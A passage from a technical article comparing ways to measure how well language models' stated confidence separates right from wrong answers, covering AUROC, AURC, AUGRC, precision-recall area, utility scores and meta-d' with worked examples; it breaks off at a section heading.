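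More distinct confidence values do not necessarily improve the ranking. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify texts and state its confidence. On one dataset it used only eight values, and it gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. They then weighted each possible digit by the probability the model gave it, which produced 630 distinct values there. The average AUROC over four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The probability of the answer token also had almost no ties, but its average AUROC was lower, at 0.623.

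The finer values were more useful for setting a threshold. With the eight original values, an operator who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7% of the answers, because the next lower threshold gave 97.9%. With the finer values, rejecting 28.1% was enough.

Ties cause more trouble in a related metric, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Merdjanovska and colleagues used this metric to compare five confidence measures. Agreement among four sampled answers ranked first, at 0.808, when they joined the curve's points with straight lines, and last, at 0.683, when they used steps. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the operator rejects every answer, so a straight line to that endpoint includes accuracy gains that no threshold can produce. Model B would score 0.90 with a straight line and 0.80 with steps.

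### How accuracy can still affect AUROC

AUROC compares the distribution of confidence among correct answers with the distribution among wrong ones. It divides each group's counts by that group's size, so the proportion of correct answers does not itself affect the score. Suppose Model A takes a harder test and gets only 40 of 100 answers right, but still gives 95% confidence to three quarters of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones. It then has 30 right and 15 wrong answers at 95%, and 10 right and 45 wrong at 60%. Its AUROC is still 0.75, but its expected calibration error rises from 0.03 to 0.36.

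In practice, the two distributions usually change when accuracy changes, because the evidence behind the confidence usually changes too. AUROC rises with the quality of that evidence, even for an ideal observer. Katyal and Fleming therefore describe it as independent of bias but still sensitive to task performance.

### Few errors make AUROC imprecise

A test with many questions can still give an imprecise AUROC if the model makes few errors. Grolleau and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance, due to Newcombe. With *A* for AUROC and *N* for the number of answers, it is:

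variance = *A*(1 − *A*) × [1 + (*N*/2 − 1) × *k*] ÷ (correct answers × wrong answers)

where *k* = (1 − *A*)/(2 − *A*) + *A*/(1 + *A*). On a large test the variance is almost proportional to 1/correct + 1/wrong, so the smaller group matters most. The formula treats confidence as continuous, which makes it only a rough guide for models that write a few round numbers.

For Model A, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.87, or 0.12 on either side. If the test had 900 more questions and the model got all of them right, the margin would shrink only to 0.11, because there would still be only 20 errors. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 cases of each kind. Grolleau and colleagues recommend an interval no more than 0.1 wide from end to end. At an AUROC of 0.75, this requires the following test sizes.

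| Accuracy | Questions needed | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 360 | 180 |
| 80% | about 570 | 114 |
| 95% | about 1,900 | 95 |
| 99% | about 9,150 | 91 |

When a model makes few errors, the confidence interval is wide but not necessarily misleading. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on credit scoring, describes tests by Engelmann and colleagues on small samples drawn from a very large set of borrowers. Even with ten defaulters, a normal approximation and bootstrapping gave similar intervals that covered the value for the full set.

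Bootstrapping means recalculating a score many times on answers redrawn at random from the original ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses 2,000 such samples to compare two confidence measures for the same answers, and discards any sample that contains only right or only wrong answers. About 2% of the samples would contain no errors if a model made four errors in 108 answers, and about 37% would if it made one.

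DeLong's test, the usual significance test for a difference between two AUROCs, works for comparing two confidence measures for the same answers. It doesn't apply directly to two language models that answered the same questions, because each model gets its own set of questions wrong.

An AUROC can have a narrow interval even when the test is poor. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, with an interval of 0.487 to 0.508. The model reported a confidence of 100 on 96% of the questions, so nearly all pairs were ties and the score could hardly move away from 0.5.

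### A medical test that one model passed without errors

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Ahmad Nazzal, August 2026) illustrates the problem of few errors. Nazzal wrote 45 short descriptions of invented patients whose symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to cognitive problems caused by depression. The descriptions varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Each model was given every description with three prompts, chose a diagnosis and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Nine descriptions were deliberately undecidable, which left 36 × 3 = 108 scored answers per model. The last column of the table uses the variance formula above.

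| Model | Right | Wrong | AUROC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 102 | 6 | 0.919 | 0.80 to 1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 102 | 6 | 0.873 | 0.72 to 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 104 | 4 | 0.786 | 0.56 to 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77 | 31 | 0.644 | 0.53 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 108 | 0 | undefined | none |

Nazzal cautiously concludes that newer or stronger models do not necessarily have more informative confidence. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC. That comparison is very weak because GPT-4.1 mini made only four errors, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would have lowered its AUROC by 0.25. GPT-5 nano's low AUROC is better supported because it is based on 31 errors, although that model was also much less accurate than the others.

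The intervals are probably too narrow, because three answers about the same patient are not independent. In an earlier run that Nazzal analysed in more detail, GPT-4.1 nano made seven errors and had an AUROC of 0.876. The errors involved only six patients, whose symptoms moderately suggested Alzheimer-type decline but whose evidence was conflicting or incomplete. After adjusting for the strength and quality of the evidence and for the prompt, Nazzal still found confidence about 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

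GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC is undefined because there were no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. Its confidence still varied with the strength and completeness of the evidence. Its Brier score of 0.063 can't replace the missing AUROC, because when every answer is right, the score's resolution and uncertainty terms are both zero and only a penalty for underconfidence remains. GPT-5.5's average confidence was only 78.6%.

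### What rising accuracy does to benchmarks

As models improve, they make fewer errors on a fixed benchmark, so estimates of their AUROC become less precise. On a test of 1,000 questions, the margin of error for a model with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.04 in either direction. At 99% accuracy, it is about 0.15, wide enough to hide most differences between models. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when there are few errors. If the key is wrong on three questions that the model answers correctly with high confidence, those answers make up three of the ten recorded errors at 99% accuracy.

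Leaving out undefined scores biases a comparison because it removes the models or conditions with the best results. In the first experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, all six models correctly recognized every word they had produced themselves. The researchers therefore computed AUROC only for words the user supplied, in two versions of the task. AUROC was still undefined in five of the 12 combinations of model and version. In four of these, the model made no errors. In the fifth, it gave every answer the same confidence, which would produce an AUROC of 0.5 if ties received half credit.

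Nazzal proposes using harder cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses, and recommends that leaderboards treat AUROC as one score among several. Models make more errors on harder questions, but these questions also change the mix, so researchers can't compare the new AUROC directly with scores from the old test. To compare older models with newer ones, they would have to run the older models on the new test too.

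### Why a study of reasoning models chose AUROC

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized confidence with agreement among repeated answers, using three models that reason at length before answering and 17 tasks. They rejected expected calibration error and the Brier score because both require confidence values that can be interpreted as probabilities. Verbalized confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement can take only a few values, such as 50% or 100% with two samples. Calibration scores would have reflected these differences of scale as well as how well each measure identified errors.

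That is a good reason to prefer AUROC for this comparison, but AUROC does not make coarse and fine scales equal. With two samples, agreement produces many ties, and each counts for only half a point. Part of the benefit of averaging agreement with verbalized confidence may come from breaking those ties. On the science and engineering tasks, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.666 for agreement, 0.758 for verbalized confidence and 0.802 for the average of the two.

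The study's most striking gain depends heavily on a small test. In mathematics, the combined measure with two samples beat verbalized confidence from a single sample by 0.129 on average, compared with 0.064 in the other subjects. One of the three mathematics tasks was a set of 60 AIME competition problems, where the gain was 0.231. Without it, the average gain in mathematics would be about 0.08. For verbalized confidence from one sample, Del and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.076 on AIME and 0.010 on a set of 1,351 mathematics questions. These figures cover only how much results vary when the models answer the same questions again, not how much they would vary with a different set of 60 problems.

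### Gamma, phi and the precision-recall area

Psychologists have often measured sensitivity with correlations instead. *Gamma*, which is common in memory research, uses the same pairs as AUROC but discards ties. It takes the number of pairs in which the correct answer has more confidence, subtracts the number in which the wrong answer does, and divides the result by the sum of the two numbers. Model A's gamma is (900 − 100) ÷ (900 + 100) = 0.80. Without ties, gamma would be 2 × AUROC − 1.

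Discarding ties is risky for language models. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and reports 100% confidence in every answer except one wrong one, which gets 90%. Gamma is a perfect 1, although the model has flagged only one of its 20 errors. AUROC is 0.525. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) proposes using ROC curves to make gamma more accurate. The paper uses "resolution" to mean sensitivity, which differs from the resolution term of the Brier score.

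Gamma is also undefined when all pairs are ties or when there are no errors. In their second experiment, Ranjan and colleagues calculated it separately for each short conversation and each source of words, and could not compute it in about 5,190 of 9,600 cases. The share of missing cases varied by model and condition, so averages over the remaining cases do not describe all conversations equally well.

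*Phi* is the Pearson correlation between confidence and correctness, with correct answers coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0. It uses the size of the confidence values as well as their order, so stretching part of the scale can change it. Fleming and Lau warn that metacognitive bias can distort both phi and gamma.

The *precision-recall area* suits a different purpose, such as flagging low-confidence answers for review. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that are flagged. Average precision, a common version of the area, averages precision over the levels of recall. The table compares Model A's results on the original test with those on the harder test described above.

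| Measure for Model A | Original test, 80% right | Harder test, 40% right |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gamma | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Phi | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Average precision for finding errors | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Average precision for finding right answers | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Average precision changes so much because its baseline is the share of answers in the target group, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains. Flagging answers at random would score 0.20 for finding errors on the original test and 0.60 on the harder one. A researcher must also state whether the target is errors or right answers, a choice that doesn't affect AUROC.

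Average precision depends on the error rate, which is useful to an operator who wants to know how much of a reviewer's time will go to correct answers. *Metrics reloaded* gives a simulated example with a rare target class, in which AUROC was 0.95 but average precision was only 0.32. This dependence is a drawback for comparing sensitivity between models with different accuracy. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that AUROC keeps the same probabilistic meaning whatever the balance between the classes.

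AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve agree on which of two confidence measures is better if one measure's curve is above the other's throughout. If the curves cross, the two areas can disagree, and the precision-recall area then favours the measure that does better among the first answers flagged, according to *Resolving power* (2023). That paper also notes that precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and one class is rare, so they do not solve the problem of a model that makes too few errors.

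## Selective risk curves and the errors left after abstaining

A selective risk curve plots a model's error rate on the questions it answers against the share of questions it answers. The errors left after abstaining depend on how many errors the model made before abstaining and on how well its confidence scores separate them from correct answers, so scores based on this curve mix accuracy with metacognitive sensitivity. The idea of a classifier that can decline to answer goes back to Chi-Keung Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

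### The curve for Model A

Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, a researcher sorts the answers from most to least confident and recalculates selective risk as coverage increases.

At full coverage, Model A's selective risk is 20%. If it answers only the 65 questions on which it is most confident, it gets 5 wrong and its selective risk is 7.7%. Its confidence does not distinguish among those 65, so answering fewer of them leaves the risk at 7.7% on average. The curve is therefore flat up to 65% coverage and then climbs to 20%. Model C has the same curve. Model B's curve is flat at 20%, because using its confidence to decide which answers to withhold is no better than choosing at random, which removes right and wrong answers in proportion.

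A single point on the curve is enough to work out what a given rule for abstaining is worth. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the formula

utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*)

where *t* is the accuracy at which answering and abstaining are equally good. Setting *t* to 90% gives the trade-off used earlier for Models A, B and C, in which a wrong answer loses nine times what a right one earns. A system that never answers scores 0, and its selective risk is undefined.

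### AURC and its extra weight on confident errors

Operators often don't know in advance what coverage they will need. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, therefore proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as a summary. For *N* answers:

AURC = (1 ÷ *N*) × sum over *k* from 1 to *N* of (errors among the *k* most confident answers ÷ *k*)

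*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the expected selective risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random. A lower AURC is better. It is 0.102 for Models A and C and 0.200 for Model B.

An error in a very confident answer raises AURC far more than other errors do. If the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk is 100% when the system gives one answer, 50% when it gives two and 33% when it gives three, even if the next two answers are right. With 100 answers ranked from most to least confident, an error in first place adds 0.052 to AURC, an error in 50th place adds 0.007, and an error in last place adds 0.0001. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) proves that on a large test AURC is the error rate with each error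 weighted by −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of answers with lower confidence. The weights average 1 across all answers, with a weight of 0.69 at the median confidence and 4.6 at the 99th percentile.

This weighting would suit an operator who plans to use only a model's few most confident answers. It also makes AURC vulnerable to mistakes in the answer key. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, compared two image-recognition systems on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One was more accurate and ranked its answers better, yet AURC gave the other the better score. A handful of very confident errors, among the 446 that the better system made, caused the reversal. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

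Ties are a further problem when language models state their confidence in a few round numbers. AURC requires a complete ranking of the answers, but Model A gives many of them the same confidence. Its AURC of 0.102 is an average over random orders within each group of tied answers. If a program listed the wrong answers first in each group, Model A's AURC would be 0.244, worse than Model B's 0.200. If it listed them last, the AURC would be 0.036. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies AURC to verbalized confidence, but its formula assumes that there are no ties. A paper that reports AURC for verbalized confidence should therefore state how it handled ties.

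Luo and colleagues also use AURC as a training target. Their method rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, and both the reward and the penalty grow with the answer's confidence rank. A lower AURC after such training could come from fewer errors or from confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones, so AURC alone isn't enough to tell whether the model's metacognitive sensitivity improved.

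### Why subtracting the ideal curve does not remove accuracy

Models with the same AURC can differ greatly in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that an AURC of 0.05 might be perfect for one classifier and no better than random for another. For example, a model with 5% errors and constant confidence has an AURC of 0.05, and so does a model with 30% errors whose confidence separates right from wrong perfectly.

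Geifman and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the AURC of an ideal ranking, which puts every right answer above every wrong one. With an error rate *r*, the ideal selective risk is zero until coverage reaches 1 − *r*, after which the system has only wrong answers left to add. The area under this ideal curve is approximately *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*), so:

excess AURC = AURC − [*r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*)]

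For 100 answers with 20 errors, the ideal area is 0.022. Excess AURC is then 0.080 for Models A and C and 0.178 for Model B.

Subtraction gives every perfect ranking a score of 0, but the score of a useless ranking still depends on accuracy. If confidence is constant, AURC equals the error rate, and excess AURC is accuracy × ln(1 ÷ accuracy). *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of two models with constant confidence. The one with 20% accuracy has an excess AURC of 0.318, and the one with 80% accuracy has 0.178. At 95% accuracy the figure would be about 0.049, so a model with no metacognitive sensitivity would score better than Model A.

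Many models also cannot reach the ideal curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows that excess AURC sums the gap to the ideal over all levels of coverage, and that part of this gap can come from outcomes that no one could have predicted from the input. Excess AURC still counts this part against the model's confidence.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* proposes dividing excess AURC by the value it would have with random confidence. At every accuracy, this normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. It is 0.45 for Model A and 1 for Model B. Normalizing removes most of the effect of accuracy but keeps the extra weight on confident errors.

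### AUGRC and its link to AUROC

Traub and colleagues proposed a different fix, replacing selective risk with *generalized risk*, which is the number of wrong answers given divided by the number of all questions, including those the system declined. When Model A answers only the 65 of 100 questions it is most confident about, it gets 5 wrong, so its generalized risk is 5%. The area under the generalized risk curve (AUGRC) is the average of this risk over all levels of coverage. It is 0.06 for Model A, or six wrong answers per 100 questions, and 0.10 for Model B.

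Because the denominator is always the total number of test answers, a confident error no longer dominates the error rate of a small group. With 100 answers ranked by confidence, an error ranked first counts about twice as much as one ranked 50th, compared with about seven times as much in AURC.

AUGRC depends only on AUROC and accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)² ÷ 2

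The identity comes from counting pairs of answers. A wrong answer adds to AUGRC at every level of coverage that includes it, so its contribution is proportional to the number of answers ranked below it. Each right answer below it forms a wrongly ordered pair with it. The other answers below it are also wrong, and since each pair of wrong answers is counted once, these pairs total about half the square of the number of wrong answers.

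Model A's AUROC of 0.75 means that the equivalent of 400 of its 1,600 pairs of right and wrong answers are in the wrong order. Its 20 wrong answers add 20² ÷ 2 = 200, for a total of 600. Dividing by 100² gives an AUGRC of 0.06. The same calculation for Model B gives (800 + 200) ÷ 100² = 0.10. Model C ranks its answers as Model A does, so its AUGRC is also 0.06.

Only the first term depends on confidence, so even with a perfect ranking, Model A's AUGRC could not fall below 0.02. If two confidence measures score the same set of answers, accuracy is fixed and AUGRC ranks the measures in the same order as AUROC, but the two metrics can give different rankings when accuracy differs.

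The table shows this for Model A on three tests: the original, the harder one from the previous section, and an easier one on which it gets 95% right. On each test, the model still gives high confidence to three quarters of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones.

| Metric for Model A | 40% right | 80% right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AURC | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
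| Excess AURC | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| AUGRC | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.013 |

AUGRC falls by more than three quarters between 80% and 95% accuracy, although metacognitive sensitivity has not changed. Normalized AURC changes only a little. Normalizing AUGRC in the same way would cancel accuracy completely and leave 2 × (1 − AUROC), a rescaling of AUROC that equals 0.50 on all three tests.

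### Whether a metric should ignore accuracy

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

- It should respond both to accuracy and to how well confidence ranks the answers.
- It should improve whenever one of those two improves and the other stays the same.
- Its treatment of the ranking should be easy to interpret, as AUROC's is.
- It should work with any kind of confidence score.
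- It should work with any measure of error, not just right or wrong.

By their assessment, AUGRC meets all five, AURC fails the second and third, and AUROC fails the first, second and fifth. AUROC fails the first because it ignores accuracy.

They then ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by AURC and by AUGRC. The two metrics gave different top threes on five of the six datasets. The rankings appeared mostly stable when the test images were resampled 500 times, so the choice of test images probably does not explain the changes. But some changes in rank involve tiny differences. On a dataset of house numbers, nine of the 13 scores had an AUGRC between 0.00338 and 0.00347. Because the experiment compares AUGRC with AURC, it is evidence about the weight given to confident errors, not about whether AUROC should take account of accuracy.

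Traub and colleagues require the metric to respond to accuracy because choosing a confidence method often changes the classifier itself. Some methods require different training, and a method that improved the ranking but made the model less accurate could still have the highest AUROC.

Galil and colleagues discuss an extreme version of this objection, in which a model's least confident right answers become wrong but keep the same confidence. If this happened to Model A's 20 right answers at 60% confidence, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%. Its AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 0.94, because every answer in the lower-confidence group would now be wrong. Its AUGRC would worsen from 0.06 to 0.095.

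Both changes are correct, but they reflect different properties. The altered model is a worse system because an operator who accepts only the answers with 95% confidence gets the same results as before, and anyone who accepts more answers gets more errors. But its confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are wrong. AUROC's insensitivity to accuracy is a fault when a buyer is choosing between complete systems, since the buyer needs a score that falls when accuracy falls. The same property is useful for measuring metacognitive sensitivity, because a score that improves whenever the model gets better at the task cannot show whether the model also got better at judging its answers.

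A combined score can mislead even a buyer. Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict stock prices. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports the same confidence. The second is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence separates right from wrong perfectly. The first model scores much better on AUGRC (0.025 against 0.18, where lower is better) and also scores better on AURC. But an investor who can't accept a 5% error rate would need the second model, whose confidence identifies the 40% of stocks it predicts without error.

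Galil and colleagues found a similar case among the 523 image classifiers they tested. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no confidence threshold brought its accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half. When the required accuracy is fixed, Galil and colleagues recommend reporting the largest coverage at which a model meets it.

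### When errors differ in cost

All the scores so far weight every error equally. Suppose that one of Model A's 20 wrong answers is about a drug dose and carries a loss of 100, while each of the other 19 carries a loss of 1. An operator who uses only the answers with 95% confidence has a total loss of 5 if the dosage answer is in the lower group and 104 if it is in the upper group. Swapping the dosage error with an error from the other group doesn't change AUROC, AURC or AUGRC.

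*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for AURC and excess AURC. If two systems give the same answers and differ only in how they order two errors that do unequal harm, both metrics score them equally, but the system that is less confident in the more harmful error is more useful. The metrics can also rank the less useful system higher. A model that is confidently right on a trivial question and doubtfully wrong on a dangerous one has a better AURC than a model that is confidently wrong on the trivial question and doubtfully right on the dangerous one, although the second model may do far less harm.

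To quantify the harm from errors, Lei and colleagues had language models compare questions four at a time and choose those where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. On a scale where a right answer is worth 1, the estimated harm from an error ranged from 0.07 to 105, with a median of 2. The resulting ranking of 1,500 questions correlated at 0.71 with one based on the judgments of 25 people. That is reasonable agreement, but the harm from an error also depends on who acts on it, which a benchmark question does not specify.

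UtilityAUC, used here in place of AURC, averages the value of a system's answers and refusals over all levels of coverage and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Half of the 15,000 test questions call for a refusal. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.823 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.730, although GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini only 62%. Gemini refused 92% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

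That comparison is weak evidence about metacognitive sensitivity because it recorded only whether each model answered or refused, not how confident it was. In a smaller test on 3,000 questions, Lei and colleagues ranked five models' responses by verbalized confidence instead. UtilityAUC rose by 0.03 to 0.07, so the confidence values contained useful information beyond the decision to answer.

AUGRC could partly account for the harm an error would do, since it accepts any measure of error. Lei and colleagues object that it would still assign no separate value to a refusal, so it could not distinguish a sensible refusal from an unnecessary one. The harm matters to a buyer, but it depends on the question and its use. A model's confidence can predict very well whether its answers are right without reflecting that harm. The decision to answer depends on both. If an unnecessary refusal carries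 a penalty of 2, as in UtilityBench, a model should answer a question with an error penalty of 10 only if its chance of being right is at least 73%. For an error penalty of 100, the threshold is 97%. Applying such thresholds requires calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking.

### The accuracy gained at a fixed coverage

A simpler option is to report accuracy before and after abstaining at one chosen coverage, as Cacioli did for four open models. At 65% coverage, Model A's accuracy rises from 80% to 92.3%, while Model B's does not change. Readers can understand these figures without knowing what an AUROC is, and the figures describe what an operator would experience.

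The gain works well for comparing confidence measures on the same answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compares the average log-probability of an answer with a check in which the same model judges its own answer. On a set of science questions, Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage was 36.9% with log-probability and 27.1% with the check. Accuracy at full coverage was the same for both measures, so the improvement came from the ranking.

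How impressive the result looks depends heavily on which point on the curve is reported. For the same model and questions, the coverage available at a 10% error rate rose from 0.9% to 46.3%. The first comparison suggests a moderate improvement, while this one suggests a change from useless to useful. A researcher who chooses the coverage after seeing the curve can therefore exaggerate a difference. Reporting a single point can also miss a place where two curves cross.

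When models are compared, their overall accuracy limits how much they can gain by abstaining. According to Rabanser and Papernot, the best possible accuracy at a given coverage is 100% if coverage is no higher than the model's overall accuracy. Otherwise it is overall accuracy divided by coverage, because the model has to include some wrong answers. The table applies this limit to Model A's three tests at 65% coverage.

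| Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy at 65% coverage | Gain in points | Largest possible gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 51.7% | 11.7 | 21.5 | 54% |
| 80% | 92.3% | 12.3 | 20.0 | 62% |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 5.0 | 66% |

Model A gains 12.3 points on the original test but only 3.3 on the easier one, where it has few errors to remove, even though its metacognitive sensitivity is the same on both. A very inaccurate model can't gain much either, because it has too few right answers to fill the chosen coverage. The possible gain is largest when accuracy equals coverage. Dividing each gain by the possible gain makes the three results more alike, but the share achieved still rises from 54% to 66% while AUROC stays at 0.75.

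## Meta-d' and the M-ratio, which correct for task performance

AUROC usually rises when a model gets better at a task, even if it gets no better at judging its own answers. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d' in 2012 to deal with this problem. It expresses metacognitive sensitivity in the same units as d', the measure of task performance in signal detection theory. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency.

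### An ideal observer whose AUROC rises with performance

Signal detection theory describes how an observer makes decisions from uncertain evidence. Suppose a model has to say whether someone deleted a "the" from a sentence, and half the sentences have a deletion. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model a single number, *x*, for how strongly the evidence favours "yes". *x* is normally distributed, with a mean of d'/2 for sentences with a deletion and −d'/2 for intact sentences. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so d' is the distance between their means in standard deviations.

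The model answers "yes" whenever *x* is above a criterion, *c*. An unbiased model has its criterion at 0, halfway between the means. Its accuracy is Φ(d'/2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

A model's answer is more likely to be right when the evidence is far from the criterion. For an unbiased model, |*x*| is that distance, and the probability of a right answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d'|*x*|)). With a d' of 2, this is 73% when *x* is 0.5 and 95% when *x* is 1.5. A model whose confidence always rises with |*x*| therefore uses all the evidence it has, and no other way of assigning confidence would give it a higher AUROC.

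The AUROC of this ideal observer follows from its d' in four steps.

1. Let *y* be the evidence in favour of the true answer, which is *x* when the truth is "yes" and −*x* when it is "no". It has a mean of d'/2 and a standard deviation of 1. The answer is right when *y* is positive, and confidence rises with |*y*|.
2. Pick two questions at random. The sum of their *y* values has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(d'/√2).
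3. The sum is always positive if both answers are right and never positive if both are wrong. If one is right and the other wrong, the sum is positive only when the right answer has more confidence, and the probability of that is the AUROC.
4. Writing *a* for accuracy, this gives Φ(d'/√2) = *a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × AUROC.

Rearranging the last line gives:

AUROC = [Φ(d'/√2) − *a*²] ÷ [2*a*(1 − *a*)]

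At a d' of 1 this is (0.7602 − 0.4781) ÷ 0.4267 = 0.66. At a d' of 2 it is (0.9214 − 0.7079) ÷ 0.2670 = 0.80.

| d' | Accuracy | Ideal observer's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Every observer in the table judges its own answers as well as its evidence allows, but AUROC still rises with d' because strongly misleading evidence becomes rarer. Most of the remaining errors have evidence close to the criterion and so get low confidence, while most correct answers have evidence far from it and get high confidence.

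Meta-d' is found by reading the table backwards, from AUROC to d'. Suppose an unbiased observer has a d' of 2, but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66. An ideal observer would have that AUROC at a d' of about 1, so meta-d' is about 1 and the M-ratio is about 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) simulated a similar case in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. Their observer answered from *x* with a d' of 2, but rated its confidence from a copy of *x* with added random noise (standard deviation 1). Its meta-d' was 1.07.

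Fleming and Lau explain why a seemingly simpler correction fails. It calculates a d' directly from confidence by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus, but the d' formula assumes that the evidence for each kind is normally distributed, with equal spread. If the evidence for "yes" and "no" meets this condition, the evidence behind right and wrong answers cannot, because the criterion cuts each normal distribution in two. In simulations, the resulting score changed with metacognitive bias.

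### Estimating meta-d' from counts

In practice, researchers fit meta-d' to the whole pattern of confidence ratings instead of converting an AUROC. They start with a table that counts responses for each combination of correct answer, answer given and confidence rating. Suppose Model A's test had consisted of 200 yes-or-no questions, with the same proportions of right and wrong answers at each confidence level as before.

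| Truth | "No", 95% | "No", 60% | "Yes", 60% | "Yes", 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Yes | 5 | 15 | 20 | 60 |

The first step ignores confidence. The type 1 hit rate is the share of "yes" questions that the model answered "yes", here 80%. The type 1 false alarm rate is the share of "no" questions that it answered "yes", here 20%. With *z* for the inverse of Φ, the standard formulas are:

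d' = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

Model A's d' is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and its criterion is 0.

The next step models the confidence ratings by adding more cut-offs, called confidence criteria, to the same scale of evidence. Model A reports 95% confidence in a "yes" answer when *x* is above an upper cut-off, and in a "no" answer when *x* is below a lower one. A scale with *k* ratings needs *k* − 1 cut-offs for each answer, so a five-point scale needs eight in total. Verbalized confidence from 0 to 100 usually has to be grouped into a few bins first.

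For any d' and set of cut-offs, the model predicts how often each rating should occur. If the criterion is 0 and the upper cut-off is *u*, the predicted share of 95% ratings among correct "yes" answers is Φ(d'/2 − *u*) ÷ Φ(d'/2). Among wrong "yes" answers, it is Φ(−d'/2 − *u*) ÷ Φ(−d'/2). The fitting program looks for the values that make the observed ratings most probable. It maximizes the likelihood:

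likelihood = product over all cells of (predicted probability of the rating, given the truth and the answer)^(count in the cell)

Meta-d' is the d' that maximizes this likelihood. The probabilities are conditional on the truth and the answer, so the fit uses only the confidence ratings and not how often the answers were right.

Model A gave 95% confidence to 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with Model A's d' of 1.68 that gave high confidence to 75% of its right answers would give it to 38% of its wrong ones. The ideal observer needs a d' of 2.22 and cut-offs at −0.72 and 0.72 to match both of Model A's percentages. Model A's meta-d' is therefore 2.22, and its M-ratio is 2.22 ÷ 1.68 = 1.32. Model C has the same counts under different confidence labels, so its M-ratio is the same.

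With only 200 questions, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an M-ratio of 1. The ratings are only about three times as probable at a meta-d' of 2.22 as at 1.68, using the best-fitting cut-offs for each value.

### Two kinds of bias in the fit

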